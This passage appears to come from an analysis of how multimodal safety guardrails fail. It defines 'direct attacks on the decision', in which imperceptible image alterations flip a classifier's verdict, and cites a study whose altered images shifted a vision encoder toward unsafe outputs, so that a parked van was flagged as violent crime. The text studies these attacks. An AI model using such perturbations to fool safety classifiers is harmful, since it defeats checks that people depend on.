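The classification also needs a category for direct attacks on the decision. In these attacks, a person who sees the model's input agrees with everyone else about what it shows and means, but a change that the person would ignore reverses the model's verdict. An ordinary misunderstanding doesn't depend on such a change. A model that misses the picnic poem will probably miss it again if somebody retypes it. The false alarm about the van, however, should disappear when the original photograph replaces the altered one.

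"Direct" describes the attacker's aim better than the mechanism. Shi and colleagues' alterations also moved the vision encoder's output closer to its output for real unsafe images, so they affected the encoder too. The researchers didn't ask the guardrails to describe the pictures. A guardrail that described a parked van and still reported a violent crime would be wrong only in its decision. If it described blood on the van, it would have read something that isn't there, which a definition of reading failure limited to missed content doesn't cover.
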